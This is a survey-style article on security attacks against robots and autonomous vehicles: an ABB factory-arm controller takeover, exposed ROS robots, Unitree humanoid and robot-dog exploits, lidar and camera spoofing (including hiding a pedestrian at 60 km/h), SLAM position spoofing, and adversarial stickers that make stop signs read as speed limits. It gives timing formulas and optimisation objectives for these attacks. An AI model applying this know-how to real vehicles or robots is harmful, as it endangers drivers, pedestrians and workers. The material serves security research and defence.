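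A casing also helps protect the gyroscope. Son and colleagues expected a phone with the same gyroscope as the crashed drone to be immune, because its compact body shields the chip. Foam and other barriers weakened the effect in their tests, but enclosing a drone's electronics can make them overheat. In *Un-Rocking Drones*, Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2023) note that such shielding requires hardware changes, and work instead on recovering the true sensor values.

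### Changing the settings of a factory arm

In *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (2017), Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues attacked a six-jointed arm made by ABB, a large manufacturer of industrial robots. They assumed an attacker who could reach the arm's controller over the factory network but had no password or inside information. They learned what they needed from public manuals and software and some reverse engineering. They then took complete control of the main computer by exploiting programming errors and built-in passwords that owners could not change.

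They then halved the gain *K* for one joint and had the arm move in a straight line. The joint corrected its errors too weakly, and the arm strayed from its normal path by less than 2 millimetres. An error that small can ruin a part and escape an operator's notice, and a slightly misplaced weld in a car body could endanger someone long after the car has left the factory.

Another attack changed what the operator saw on the screen of the arm's handheld control unit. The researchers replaced the unit's software so that the screen showed "motors off" and "manual" when the motors were on and the arm was running automatically. An operator who believed the display might walk up to a machine that was about to move.

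A separate safety board, made mostly of fixed circuits and relays, could stop the arm, and the emergency button was wired directly to that board. An intruder in the main computer could not simply reprogram the board. But it responded only to particular dangerous conditions, which did not include a weld 2 millimetres out of place, and the button helped only if somebody noticed that something was wrong.

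The team did not fully test the most destructive attack. They prepared false calibration data meant to drive the joints past their physical limits, but did not start the arm, because their installation had cost around $75,000 and safety rules applied. A technician who normally ran the robot looked at the files and confirmed that the effect would be destructive. The researchers had no access to ABB's YuMi, an arm that works beside people without a cage, but they inferred from its software that an intruder could probably switch it from manual to automatic mode without touching a physical switch.

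ABB patched or mitigated all the flaws before publication. It said one weakness, the poorly disguised file of user passwords, was intentional because the login system was meant more to prevent mistakes than to keep out attackers. Alias Robotics, a robot security firm, later tested the same model of arm with a compact version of the controller and found old and new flaws. A supplier of some parts told the firm it would not issue patches because it no longer supported the products.

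### How common weak protection was

Three machines are too few to show what was typical, but several surveys from 2017 and 2018 also found security flaws in robots. In *Hacking Robots Before Skynet*, Cerrudo and Apa (2017) examined robots for homes, businesses and factories. Their employer, the consultancy IOActive, counted nearly 50 flaws in the software of six vendors after six months of work, including missing authentication, weak cryptography and insecure communications.

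IOActive (2017) said Rethink Robotics appeared to have fixed the main problems in its arms by February 2017. Universal Robots, another maker of arms that work beside people, told Fortune (2017) in August that it was aware of the report. IOActive publicised its findings with a video of a small humanoid robot laughing maniacally and stabbing a tomato with a screwdriver.

Quarta and colleagues also asked 50 robotics specialists about their practices, and 20 replied. About 30 per cent had robots that were accessible from the internet, and 76 per cent had never commissioned a professional security assessment. With so few replies, these percentages are only a rough guide. The team also used search engines that index devices on the internet and found 28 exposed industrial robots. Trend Micro, a security company involved in the study, reports tens of thousands of exposed devices, but these are industrial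 devices of all kinds, which may or may not be connected to robots.

DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues (*Scanning the Internet for ROS*, 2018) made the most systematic count of ROS systems exposed to the internet. ROS, the Robot Operating System, is a set of programs that researchers widely use to run robots, and the Raven II's software was partly based on it. The designers of ROS deliberately left out security. Its central program accepts any program that connects to it, so it should never be open to the internet.

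The team scanned all of the roughly 3.7 billion public IPv4 addresses three times, in December 2017 and January 2018. They found 144, 122 and 102 computers running ROS, in 28 countries. More than 70 per cent of these computers' addresses belonged to universities or research institutions. In the three scans, 19, 13 and 12 of the computers appeared to be real robots, and many of the others were running simulations. The researchers inferred this from the names of data channels, without opening any, so some of the apparent robots may have been something else. The scans probably missed other robots that were switched off at the time.

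Two of the exposed robots belonged to the researchers. One was a Baxter, a two-armed robot that they had connected to the internet for an earlier project and forgotten to disconnect. With permission, they also tested Herb2, a University of Washington robot that had been online for an important demonstration. They remotely watched through its camera, made it speak and moved its neck, although they first had to ask the laboratory for a file describing the neck command.

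Only a few dozen research robots were exposed. The rate of carelessness among experts is more worrying, because the team measuring the problem was among those with exposed robots.

### Humanoids and robot dogs in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 legged robots were on general sale, and researchers found familiar weaknesses in those made by the Chinese company Unitree. On 20 September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published an attack called UniPwn, which affected two four-legged models, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1.

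Owners use Bluetooth to connect Unitree robots to Wi-Fi. According to *CVE-2025-35027* in NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, an attacker could enter a command in place of the Wi-Fi details, and the robot would run it. This gave the attacker complete control of the robot's computer. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* quotes the researchers' warning that an infected robot could find and infect others within Bluetooth range without human help.

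Unitree was slow to respond. The disclosure record, *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), dates the first contact to 14 May and reports that the company said in July that a fix might take years. According to Particle News, Unitree acknowledged the problems on 29 September, nine days after publication, and said that most fixes were complete. Disclosure apparently sped up the work, or the July estimate had been very pessimistic.

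Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, found both sophisticated defences and critical weaknesses in the G1. Particle News reports that an audit by the same author's firm, Alias Robotics, also found that the robot sent data about itself to servers in China every five minutes without telling the user. This is a different kind of problem from an attack, because no intruder is involved.

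More flaws followed in February 2026, when *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) described two ways to run code on the Go2. One exploited an internal messaging system that, like a car's basic CAN bus, did not check who had sent a message. Laflamme linked the code to a button combination on the robot's handheld controller. The link survived a restart, so the code would run again whenever somebody pressed those buttons.

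The same month, *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the database of the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, recorded that attackers could obtain the keys that protected Unitree's software updates, then alter an update and have a robot accept it as genuine. The problem appeared to affect every model then on sale, but nobody had publicly documented a complete attack through the update process.

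On 27 August Laflamme published *UniBLEed*, which describes two attacks on the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid for education and research. One starts from the robot's own Wi-Fi or a network cable, and the other from Bluetooth. Laskov (2026) points out in *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* that both require the attacker to be nearby. The Bluetooth attack can reach the computer that controls the robot's locomotion.

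By then, Unitree had fixed part of the problem. In July it corrected an online check of who owned which robot, closing a route that attackers could use to target other people's G1s. But The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) found no confirmed software version that fixed either flaw.

These disclosures mostly demonstrate control of a computer without showing the physical consequences. Koetsier (2026), in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, reports a more direct test from the robotics conference IROS that October, in which a hacked humanoid stabbed a model of a human hand. The Unitree flaws are all in ordinary networking and update software, rather than in the learned models that interpret a robot's surroundings. Other researchers have misdirected such models with written signs.

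### Robots compared with cars

| Machine | Who operates it | Where the attacker has to be | What a safe stop requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep Cherokee | A driver inside | Anywhere on the carrier's network | Working brakes and steering, and somewhere to pull over |
| Raven II | A surgeon at a console, with staff near the robot | On the network between them | Arms that hold still, and a way to finish the operation |
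| Home-built drone | A pilot on the ground | 10 cm away in the test | Working rotors until it lands |
| ABB arm | Factory staff outside a cage | On a network that reaches the controller | Cutting power to the motors |
| Unitree G1 | Usually a laboratory or university | Within Bluetooth or Wi-Fi range | Enough control to avoid falling on anyone |

The Jeep attack had by far the longest demonstrated range. Robots can be just as exposed if their owners connect them to the internet, as Herb2's owners did, and strangers have hijacked household robots through their online services. Even a short-range attack can spread if infected robots infect others nearby, although this matters less for a few humanoids in a laboratory than for hundreds of thousands of cars on the road.

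Some robots are easier to secure because trained people operate them. Bonaci and colleagues note that remote surgery has staff at both ends, who can agree on a secret by telephone before they start. A car's driver, by contrast, has nobody to call and little time to act at 70 miles per hour.

The factory arm is the easiest of these machines to make safe, because once its motors stop it can do little harm to anyone outside the cage. If the Raven loses power, brakes hold its main joints, but the patient is still on the operating table. A drone without power falls, and a walking humanoid may topple onto someone nearby. An emergency switch is therefore not enough for these machines, or for a car in traffic, because some part of the control system has to keep working, out of the attacker's reach, until the machine has come safely to rest.

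## Laboratory and road tests of lidar and camera spoofing

In 2015 Petit and colleagues used light to attack two vehicle sensors, an ibeo LUX 3 lidar and a Mobileye C2-270 camera. Like the loudspeaker that crashed a drone, the light did not change the target's software or send anything over its network. They assumed an attacker with little money, and newspapers reported that $60 worth of parts could stop a self-driving car. Petit had not tried this on a car, and researchers did not spoof the lidar of a vehicle driven by software until almost ten years later.

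### False walls one metre from a real one

Petit and colleagues placed the lidar one metre from a wall. A light detector picked up the lidar's pulses and triggered electronics that waited a set time, then fired a laser of the same wavelength back at the sensor.

To make a copy of the wall appear at a distance *d*, the attacker has to make it arrive later than the real echo by

Δ*t* = 2(*d* − 1 m) / *c*

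For a false wall at 50 metres, the delay is 98 metres divided by 3 × 10⁸ metres per second, or about 327 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). A copy that arrives after the lidar's listening time of 1,330 nanoseconds has no effect.

The lidar could not distinguish these copies from its own pulses because its pulses were all alike and carried nothing to show which device had sent them. It registered when light arrived and which way the sensor was facing at that moment. The pulses also went out at a fixed rhythm, so an attacker could predict when the next one was due.

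A copy of the wall appeared at about 50 metres. The team produced walls at 40, 50 and 70 metres by firing several copies in a row. The lidar's built-in software, which groups points into objects and tracks them over time, classified the walls as large unknown objects and sometimes as cars. But it could not track them steadily, and within 0.46 seconds it registered one false wall as three new objects.

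This instability could help or hurt an attacker. A driving program that ignores objects until they persist for a while might discard the wall, while a more cautious one might brake for anything large in its path.

They also could not place a wall closer than 20 metres, even when they added no delay on purpose. They attribute this to a 64-nanosecond delay in their cables and circuits. But because the light travels out and back, 64 nanoseconds should move a wall by only about 10 metres. About half of the delay is therefore unexplained, though this does not affect the main result.

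### Blinding the camera

A camera adapts to bright light by shortening its exposure and amplifying the signal less. This adjustment takes time and has a limit, and Petit and colleagues tried to exploit both.

A cluster of infrared lights, half a metre away in a dark room, blinded the camera for 5.3 seconds. The lights were on for about five of those seconds, and the camera recovered 0.3 seconds after they went off. The camera never adapted to a red laser, and the team recorded the blinding time as infinite. This seems to mean that the picture remained unusable while the beam was on, not that the beam destroyed the camera.

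The laser was hard to aim because its beam was only 1.5 millimetres wide at half a metre and the camera's lens was about 5 millimetres across. Infrared light was easier to aim and invisible to people, but a steady infrared light had little effect in the brighter of the two test conditions. That condition was only 250 lux, dimmer than many offices and far dimmer than daylight.

In the test that came closest to driving, the team showed the camera dashcam footage on a tablet while a simulator supplied a speed reading of 130 km/h. The device detected the car ahead until the team switched on the laser, when its display went blank. On a real road, the driver would have lost a warning but could still have seen the car.

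### The reports of stopped cars

The story reached the press in September 2015, two months before Petit presented the paper at Black Hat Europe. The Los Angeles Times' *Lasers pose risk to self-driving cars, researcher finds* (2015) reported that about $60 worth of parts could confuse a self-driving car, and quoted Petit as saying, "I can spoof thousands of objects". Physics Today's *Self-driving cars could be vulnerable to hacking* (2015), summarising a BBC report, made the stronger claim that the false objects had caused a car to slow down or stop completely. The Daily Star's *Researcher claims to hack self-driving cars* said the attack worked from up to 100 metres away.

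The paper supports only part of this. The lidar experiments used no car, so they did not show one slowing down or stopping. The published results show a few false walls, and the lidar's software could track at most 65 objects at once. The light detector and laser together cost about $44, but the team also used two laboratory pulse generators and an oscilloscope. Petit told reporters that something else could easily replace the generator.

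The 100-metre figure is the laser's reach. The team did no range tests, and they expected receiving the lidar's pulses to be harder than sending false ones. They calculated that neighbouring pulses would be 1.47 metres apart at 100 metres, so their 5-millimetre-wide detector would probably have missed them. Digital Trends' *You can create chaos for a self driving car for only 60* was more careful and called the range theoretical. A commentator who had seen Petit present the work in July complained in Robohub's *Tricking LIDAR and robocars* (2015) of "truth and misconceptions" in the coverage, and considered malicious software in a car's control computers a far greater concern.

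### Radar, ultrasound and cameras on a Tesla

In 2016 a Chinese team, Yan, Xu and Liu, presented *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles* at the hacker conference DEF CON. In the laboratory and outdoors on a Tesla Model S, they tested attacks on radar, cameras and ultrasonic sensors, which measure short distances by timing echoes of sound. The car had no lidar, so their work complements Petit's.

Researchers at Zhejiang University's USSLab used off-the-shelf equipment to spoof sensors and to jam them by drowning out their real signals. The laboratory's summary, *Securing Sensors of Self-Driving Vehicles*, reports that the attacks caused a Tesla's "blindness and malfunction". It adds that these failures could lead to crashes, which is an inference from what happened to the sensors.

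The team regarded such attacks as a new stage in the history of car hacking. The slides by Liu, Yan and Xu, also titled *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles*, list attacks on the CAN bus first, then attacks on internet-connected cars, and finally attacks on the automatic systems of autonomous cars. This places sensor spoofing in the same history as the Jeep takeover, although spoofing does not require access to the car's network.

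### False points closer than the attacker

Petit's false walls always appeared farther away than the equipment that produced them, so an attacker in the road ahead would be a closer obstacle than the false wall. In *Illusion and Dazzle* (2017), Shin, Kim and colleagues overcame this limitation on a different lidar, the Velodyne VLP-16.

With their equipment 12 metres from a VLP-16 lidar, the team produced false points in the space between by predicting the lidar's next pulse. The lidar fired at a constant rate, about once every 55 microseconds, so an attacker who received one pulse could predict when the next would come. A false echo could then reach the lidar sooner after that next pulse than any real reflection from the attacker's position.

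The lidar turned as it fired, so this worked only because its receiver stayed open to light from the attacker's direction for several pulses. At its top speed the VLP-16 turns through 7,200 degrees per second. It has to wait at most 667 nanoseconds for an echo from its maximum range of 100 metres, and in that time it turns by

7,200 × 667 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 0.0048 degrees

A receiver about 0.005 degrees wide would have been enough. Shin and colleagues estimated the actual width at 2 degrees, some 400 times as much. A narrower receiver would leave less room for false points, but it would also be less sensitive to real echoes.

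The team could create at most ten false points at a time. They argue that ten are enough to be dangerous, because at a distance of 55 metres they span 1.9 metres, about the width of a car. A car travelling at 60 miles per hour needs those 55 metres to brake, so it would have no time to check whether the points were real. This assumes that the car's software would treat ten points as an obstacle, which the team could not test because Velodyne supplied no software that recognised objects.

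Shin and colleagues' other attack required no timing. A weak infrared laser filled part of the lidar's field of view with random points, and a stronger one blinded the lidar completely in that direction. When the strong beam struck the lidar's curved glass cover at an angle, false points also appeared in directions where there was no laser. An attacker driving in the next lane might use this effect to put false points directly in front of the target car. The researchers suspected that the glass was bending or reflecting the light, but could not open the device to check.

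A lidar can easily detect that a strong light is blinding it, though the team found no such warning in the VLP-16. Detection does not restore the measurements, and a car that pulls over in dense traffic because it cannot measure its surroundings may create a new danger.

### Random timing and pulse fingerprints

Petit's and Shin's teams both recommended making the pulses less predictable. If the interval between pulses varies slightly at random, an attacker cannot predict the next pulse and send a fake echo in advance. Petit and colleagues also suggested that the lidar occasionally skip a pulse but keep its receiver on, since any signal it then receives must come from another source.

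Manufacturers have since adopted random pulse timing, mainly to stop lidars from interfering with one another. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) compares nine models and lists random timing for none of the three Velodyne lidars from 2016 and 2017, but for five of the six models from 2019 onwards. According to *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, presented in February 2025), random timing defeats attacks that rely on predicting the lidar's pulses to place false objects.

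This defence does not stop attacks that hide real objects. An attacker can fire pulses so rapidly that some always arrive while the lidar is detecting reflections. The lidar then registers random distances instead of real ones, and a car or pedestrian appears as scattered points that the software no longer recognises.

Pulse fingerprinting is a stronger defence. The lidar sends pulses in pairs, varies the gap between the two at random, and accepts only echoes with the same gap. But it has to allow some error in measuring the gap, and rapid pulses can match it by chance. If *T*ₐ is the interval between the attacker's pulses and *T*α the error that the lidar tolerates, Sato and colleagues put the chance of success at

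*P* = min(1, *T*α / *T*ₐ)

With a tolerance of 40 nanoseconds, for example, pulses 80 nanoseconds apart would succeed half the time, and pulses 40 nanoseconds apart would always succeed.

A laser that fires this fast overheats and becomes too weak to drown out the real echo. In practice this protected two fingerprinting lidars made by Hesai, the AT128 and the XT32, which never lost more than about 20 per cent of their points to the older form of the attack. Sato and colleagues got around this by firing only when the lidar was facing the object they wanted to hide, which kept the laser off for up to 97 per cent of the time. They then removed all the points in the target area from the AT128 and 96 per cent from the XT32. A third fingerprinting lidar, made by Livox, had such a loose check that the older attack worked on it too.

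Fingerprinting made the attack harder without stopping it. A longer code would be more difficult to match, but each additional pulse adds laser power, and eye-safety limits restrict how much a lidar can emit.

Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, avoided the problem of imitating pulses altogether by using mirrors. If a pulse hits a mirror, travels on to another object and returns the same way, the lidar registers a point at the distance

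*d* = *d*(lidar to mirror) + *d*(mirror to object)

in the direction of the mirror, where there may be nothing. A mirror tilted differently can send the pulses away and hide whatever stands behind it. The mirrors cost about $60, and on a test vehicle that the open-source driving software Autoware was operating, the false points triggered emergency braking.

In this attack, mirrors return the lidar's own light, so a check of the pulse's origin would accept it. Wet roads, windows and glossy cars can cause similar errors without an attacker. A defence against mirrors would also have to handle these ordinary reflections, so it is as much a matter of accuracy as of security.

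### A lidar at 60 km/h

Until 2025 nobody had shown that lidar spoofing worked at normal driving speeds. In the experiments that Sato and colleagues reviewed, the target moved at no more than 5 km/h and the attacker was at most 15 metres away. At longer distances aiming becomes the main problem, since a one-degree error puts the laser 1.7 metres off target at 100 metres.

The team solved this by tracking the light the lidar emits. An infrared camera located the source of the pulses, and a motor turned the lasers to follow it. In an indoor comparison, software trained to recognise the lidar in ordinary camera images failed at 10 metres, while the infrared method succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time at 20 metres. The equipment cost about $2,300, plus about $11,400 for laboratory instruments and a laptop, though the team thought much cheaper instruments would work.

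On a private road, a person drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane. The attack equipment was 10 metres from the pedestrian and began firing when the car was about 110 metres away. The team made four runs at each of six speeds up to 60 km/h and measured how often recognition software failed to detect the pedestrian. The attack was no less effective at higher speeds.

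In the headline result, the attack had a success rate of at least 96 per cent until the car was 20 metres from the pedestrian, which is the braking distance at 60 km/h without reaction time. That test used a Livox Horizon lidar, which has no fingerprinting. Results for the AT128, which has it, are harder to interpret because the software often missed the pedestrian even without an attack. The table compares failures with and without an attack at 60 km/h.

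| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

During the attack on the Horizon, the software almost never detected a pedestrian that it otherwise always detected. The attack was just as effective against the AT128 beyond 40 metres, but had no effect between 20 and 30 metres. Sato and colleagues explain that their equipment often failed to receive the lidar's pulses at close range, and therefore did not fire. Fingerprinting was partly responsible, because it meant they had to synchronise with the lidar.

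The team also spoofed a wall in front of the moving car. At 60 km/h they could inject about 1,000 points when the wall was 20 to 30 metres away, but the target was a Velodyne VLP-32c, an older lidar with predictable timing.

In a separate experiment, the team tested the attacks on a small self-driving development vehicle with a VLP-32c lidar and Autoware driving software. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres before an inflatable model of an SUV. When the team hid the model from the lidar, the vehicle drove into it at up to 5 km/h. In another run, at up to 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped in front of a wall that did not exist and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted.

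These tests are the clearest demonstrations that false lidar data can cause a collision or block a road. But the fast car had a human driver, and the self-driving vehicle was moving at little more than walking pace when it hit the model. Sato and colleagues consider it very likely that the results would carry over to higher speeds. The aiming evidently would, but the reaction to a pedestrian who disappears at 40 metres and reappears at 20 would depend on the driving system.

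### Misleading a vehicle about its position

A self-driving car also uses lidar to work out where it is. Its software shifts and turns the latest scan until it fits a stored map or earlier scans, a process called scan matching. If an attacker can disturb the fit, the software may misjudge the car's position and steer it out of its lane, even though the steering itself works correctly. Both of the following studies cite an estimate that an error of 0.29 metres is enough for the car to touch the lane line on a local road, and 0.74 metres on a highway.

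Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025), in *SLAMSpoof*, looked for the places where scan matching is most fragile. A tunnel is an easy example. Its walls fix a car's position from side to side, but they look the same all the way along, so they say little about how far the car has travelled. To find such weak directions, the team used the matrix

**H** = Σ **J**ᵢᵀ**J**ᵢ

where **J**ᵢ describes how the mismatch of point *i* changes when the assumed position changes. The smallest eigenvalue of **H** belongs to the direction that the scan constrains least. The software corrects its position by **H**⁻¹**b**, where **b** combines the remaining mismatches, so when that eigenvalue is close to zero, a small false mismatch can cause a large shift. The team searched a route for spots where the few points that fix the weak direction lie close together, within the 80 degrees that one attacker can disturb.

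They then attacked a ground vehicle and calculated its position with three common programs. Removing points caused errors of 8.4, 6.1 and 4.2 metres, and adding a false wall caused errors of 4.8, 4.1 and 2.8 metres. The paper's summary gives errors of more than 4.2 metres for all three programs, which is true only of removal. Adding a wall had worked better than removing points in simulations, but the team could insert points in only 8 to 10 of the real lidar's 32 layers.

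The attack was easier because the programs relied on lidar alone and because the team limited the lidar's range to 50 metres to create more variation along the route. At full range, the sensor might have picked up distant landmarks outside the attacker's reach.

A year later, the same group described an attack that did not need a weak spot. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) injected a false flat or L-shaped wall and changed its distance at a steady rate, so that the false points pulled the estimate in a consistent direction. The wall must not move too quickly, because matching programs discard pairs of points that are too far apart. With a limit of 1 metre per scan and about ten scans a second, the best speed should be around 10 metres per second, and in simulation it was 9.8. Halving the limit also halved the best speed.

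In simulated drives across a university campus, the moving wall caused an error of at least 3 metres in 87.2 per cent of trials, compared with 22.8 per cent for a stationary one. Indoors, with a real lidar, the success rate was close to 100 per cent for all three programs tested. That rate comes from running the programs 100 times on each recording with different random settings, not from 100 separate attacks.

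The 2025 paper had suggested motion sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, as a defence. Two of the programs in the 2026 tests already used them and failed anyway, because they blended the motion data with the false lidar data. The group's new defence keeps the two apart. It calculates speed and direction from the motion sensors alone and compares them with the lidar's estimate:

*D* = *w*₁ × (error in direction) + *w*₂ × (error in speed)

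When *D* exceeds a threshold, the vehicle stops using the lidar's estimate and navigates by its motion sensors until the attack ends, then restarts the scan matching.

In simulation, 96 per cent of the alarms were correct and the system caught 97 per cent of the false estimates. The team tuned the weights on one course and tested them on others, but acknowledge that choosing good weights for an unknown route remains difficult. The defence is designed for sudden errors, so an attacker who shifted the estimate slowly enough might stay below the threshold. Motion sensors also drift, so a vehicle cannot rely on them for long. However, laser light does not affect them, which gives this check an advantage over comparing one lidar with another.

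### How far the results apply to robotaxis

| Experiment | What it can show | What it leaves open about a commercial robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Petit and colleagues, bench | A lidar can accept copies of its own pulses | Whether the attack works outdoors or changes how a car drives |
| Yan and colleagues, Tesla | Sensors on a complete car can fail under attack | How a car with lidar and no responsible driver would respond |
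| Shin and colleagues, bench | False points can appear closer than the attacker | Whether software would brake for ten points |
| Sato and colleagues, 60 km/h | An attacker can aim at a fast car and hide a pedestrian from its lidar | What a self-driving system would do next |
| Sato and colleagues, Autoware | False lidar data can make a vehicle crash or stop | The effect at speed, with newer lidars and other kinds of sensor |
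| Yahia and colleagues, Autoware | Mirrors can trigger emergency braking | Whether a company's software filters out such reflections |
| Nagata and colleagues, 2025 and 2026 | Lidar-based position estimates can be wrong by metres | Whether independent position checks would catch the error |

The largest gap in these tests is that no experiment in the table attacked several kinds of sensor at once on a moving self-driving vehicle. Guesmi and Shafique write that developers such as Waymo and Baidu mostly combine cameras with lidar, assuming that at least one sensor will be reliable under most conditions. Shin and colleagues doubted that this was a complete defence, since researchers had already fooled radar, cameras and ultrasonic sensors. Sato and colleagues consider it far from sufficient. But researchers had fooled these sensors in separate experiments. Petit's team planned to attack several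 at once.

Additional sensors probably help more against attacks that hide obstacles than against attacks that add fake ones. If an attacker hides a pedestrian from the lidar, a camera can still detect the person, and the car has good reason to brake. If the attacker adds a fake wall to the lidar data, the camera shows an empty road, and the software has to decide whether to ignore an obstacle that may be real. Companies can reduce the risk of collisions by making cars brake when any sensor detects an obstacle, but this also makes it easier for someone at the roadside to stop them.

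Before publishing, Sato and colleagues informed companies that develop highly automated cars with lidar. They acknowledge that robotaxis such as Waymo's may have their own countermeasures, which outsiders cannot examine.

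## Experiments with altered road signs

Altering a road sign attacks the learned model rather than the sensor, but the alteration still has to reach the model through a camera. Until 2016, researchers studying adversarial examples in neural networks had assumed that an attacker could feed an image file directly into the software and set every pixel. Someone who tampers with a road sign cannot do this. The printer, the light and the car's camera all affect the pixels that reach the model, so a small alteration might be lost.

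### Printed pictures and a phone camera

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether it would. They attacked Inception v3, a classifier that sorts photographs into everyday categories such as washing machines and hamsters, and they had full knowledge of the model. Their simplest method, which they call "fast", alters an image *x* with true label *y* in one step:

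*x′* = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*J*(*x*, *y*))

Here *J* is the model's loss, a number that grows as the model gives the true label a lower probability. The gradient ∇ₓ*J* measures how each pixel affects the loss. The method moves every pixel value by the same amount *ε*, up or down, whichever increases the loss. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and at *ε* = 16 people notice faint noise at most. Two other methods take many small steps, one to make the true label less likely and the other to push the model towards the label it gave the lowest probability for the original picture.

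The team printed clean and altered pictures on office paper and photographed the pages with a phone, indoors and roughly head-on. Software then cut out each picture and passed it to the classifier. The table gives the results for *ε* = 16, with 102 randomly chosen pictures for each method. Its last column shows how many of the successful alterations stopped working once printed and photographed.

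| Method | Altered files labelled correctly | Photographs of altered prints labelled correctly | Alterations undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Many small steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

For comparison, the classifier correctly labelled 71 to 80 per cent of the photographs of unaltered prints. The method that almost never failed on image files was therefore the weakest on printed images. Its changes were finely adjusted to exact pixel values, and Kurakin and colleagues found that blur, noise and image compression easily destroyed such changes, while brighter or dimmer light had little effect. The cruder fast method worked almost as well on prints as on files. If the attacker used only pictures on which the fast method had already worked with high confidence, the classifier labelled just 5.1 per cent of the photographs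 correctly.

Some of the printed pictures also fooled a phone app that ran a different model. The team had not accounted for the printer or the camera when designing the alterations, so they regarded their success rates as a minimum.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the set-up with six pictures and 113 photographs from a newer phone. The simple attacks, including the fast one, did worse than in the earlier experiment: after printing, the classifier labelled the photographs correctly. When the attack took the printer's distortions into account, accuracy fell to zero in many cases. Six pictures are too few to overturn the earlier figures, but in both experiments attacks were much more effective when they accounted for printing.

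### What changes on the road

Road signs are harder to attack than the printed pictures that Kurakin's team photographed with a nearly still phone. A car approaches a sign from far away and often at an angle, so the sign grows from a few pixels to a large part of the image. Light and weather also vary. Kurakin's team could alter the whole picture, but an attacker on the street can change only the sign, and the background varies with the camera's position. The alteration has to be large enough for a camera to pick up at a distance, and it has to use colours that a printer can reproduce.

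Eykholt and colleagues, who released their study in 2017 and published it at a computer vision conference in 2018, built all of these conditions into one calculation. They looked for the alteration *δ* that minimises

*λ*‖*M* · *δ*‖ₚ + NPS + 𝔼[ *J*( *f*(*x*ᵢ + *T*ᵢ(*M* · *δ*)), *y\** ) ]

where *f* is the classifier and *y\** the wrong label that the attacker wants.

The first term measures the size of the change, and *λ* sets how heavily that size is penalized. Lowering *λ* allows the pattern to go from faint to as bold as necessary.

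*M* is a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that confines the change to chosen parts of the sign. The team shaped it like graffiti, which people expect to see on road signs and ignore. Its position also mattered, so they first ran the calculation on the whole sign, with a penalty for changing many places at once, which concentrated the changes where the classifier was most sensitive. They then put the mask there and ran the calculation again.

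NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot produce:

NPS = Σ Π |*p̂* − *p′*|

For each colour *p̂* in the pattern, the score multiplies the colour's distances from all the printable colours *p′*, then adds up these products. If a colour exactly matches a printable one, one of its distances is zero, so its product is zero.

The last term averages the loss over many pictures *x*ᵢ of the sign, so a pattern that fools the classifier from only one spot scores badly. *T*ᵢ rotates and scales the pattern to match the sign in each picture. Some of the pictures were real photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light, and the team made others by cropping and brightening images on a computer. They included real photographs because they suspected that artificial variation alone would miss some physical effects.

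### Stickers on a stop sign

The team built two classifiers to attack. LISA-CNN, trained on 17 common American signs, classified 91 per cent of its test images correctly, and GTSRB-CNN, trained on a German collection, 95.7 per cent. The team had no German stop sign to experiment on, so they replaced the stop signs in the German collection with American ones.

In the stationary tests, the researchers photographed each altered sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. They used the widest angle, 60 degrees, only at 5 feet, and took every picture from 25 feet or farther head-on. They counted an attack as a success only if the classifier gave the altered sign the label the attacker wanted and had correctly labelled an unaltered sign from the same position.

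In the drive-by tests, the researchers began filming with a phone about 250 feet from the sign and drove straight towards it at up to 20 miles per hour. They classified only every tenth frame of the video, since a real car would probably not process every frame.

| Alteration | Classifier | Label the attacker wanted | Stationary tests | Drive-by tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 100% |
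| Stickers that look like graffiti lettering | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 10 of 15 | Not reported |
| Black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |
| Faded arrow on a right-turn sign | LISA-CNN | Stop | 11 of 15 | Not reported |

Some of the attacks succeeded only narrowly. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave the stickered sign a 37 per cent probability of being a speed limit sign and a 31 per cent probability of being a stop sign. GTSRB-CNN often gave the wrong answer a probability above 95 per cent. The drive-by figures matter more, because a car is likely to combine several frames before it acts. If more than four in five frames are wrong in the same way, a majority vote will be wrong too.

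The method was not limited to road signs. One sticker made Inception v3 label a microwave as a phone in nine of ten positions.

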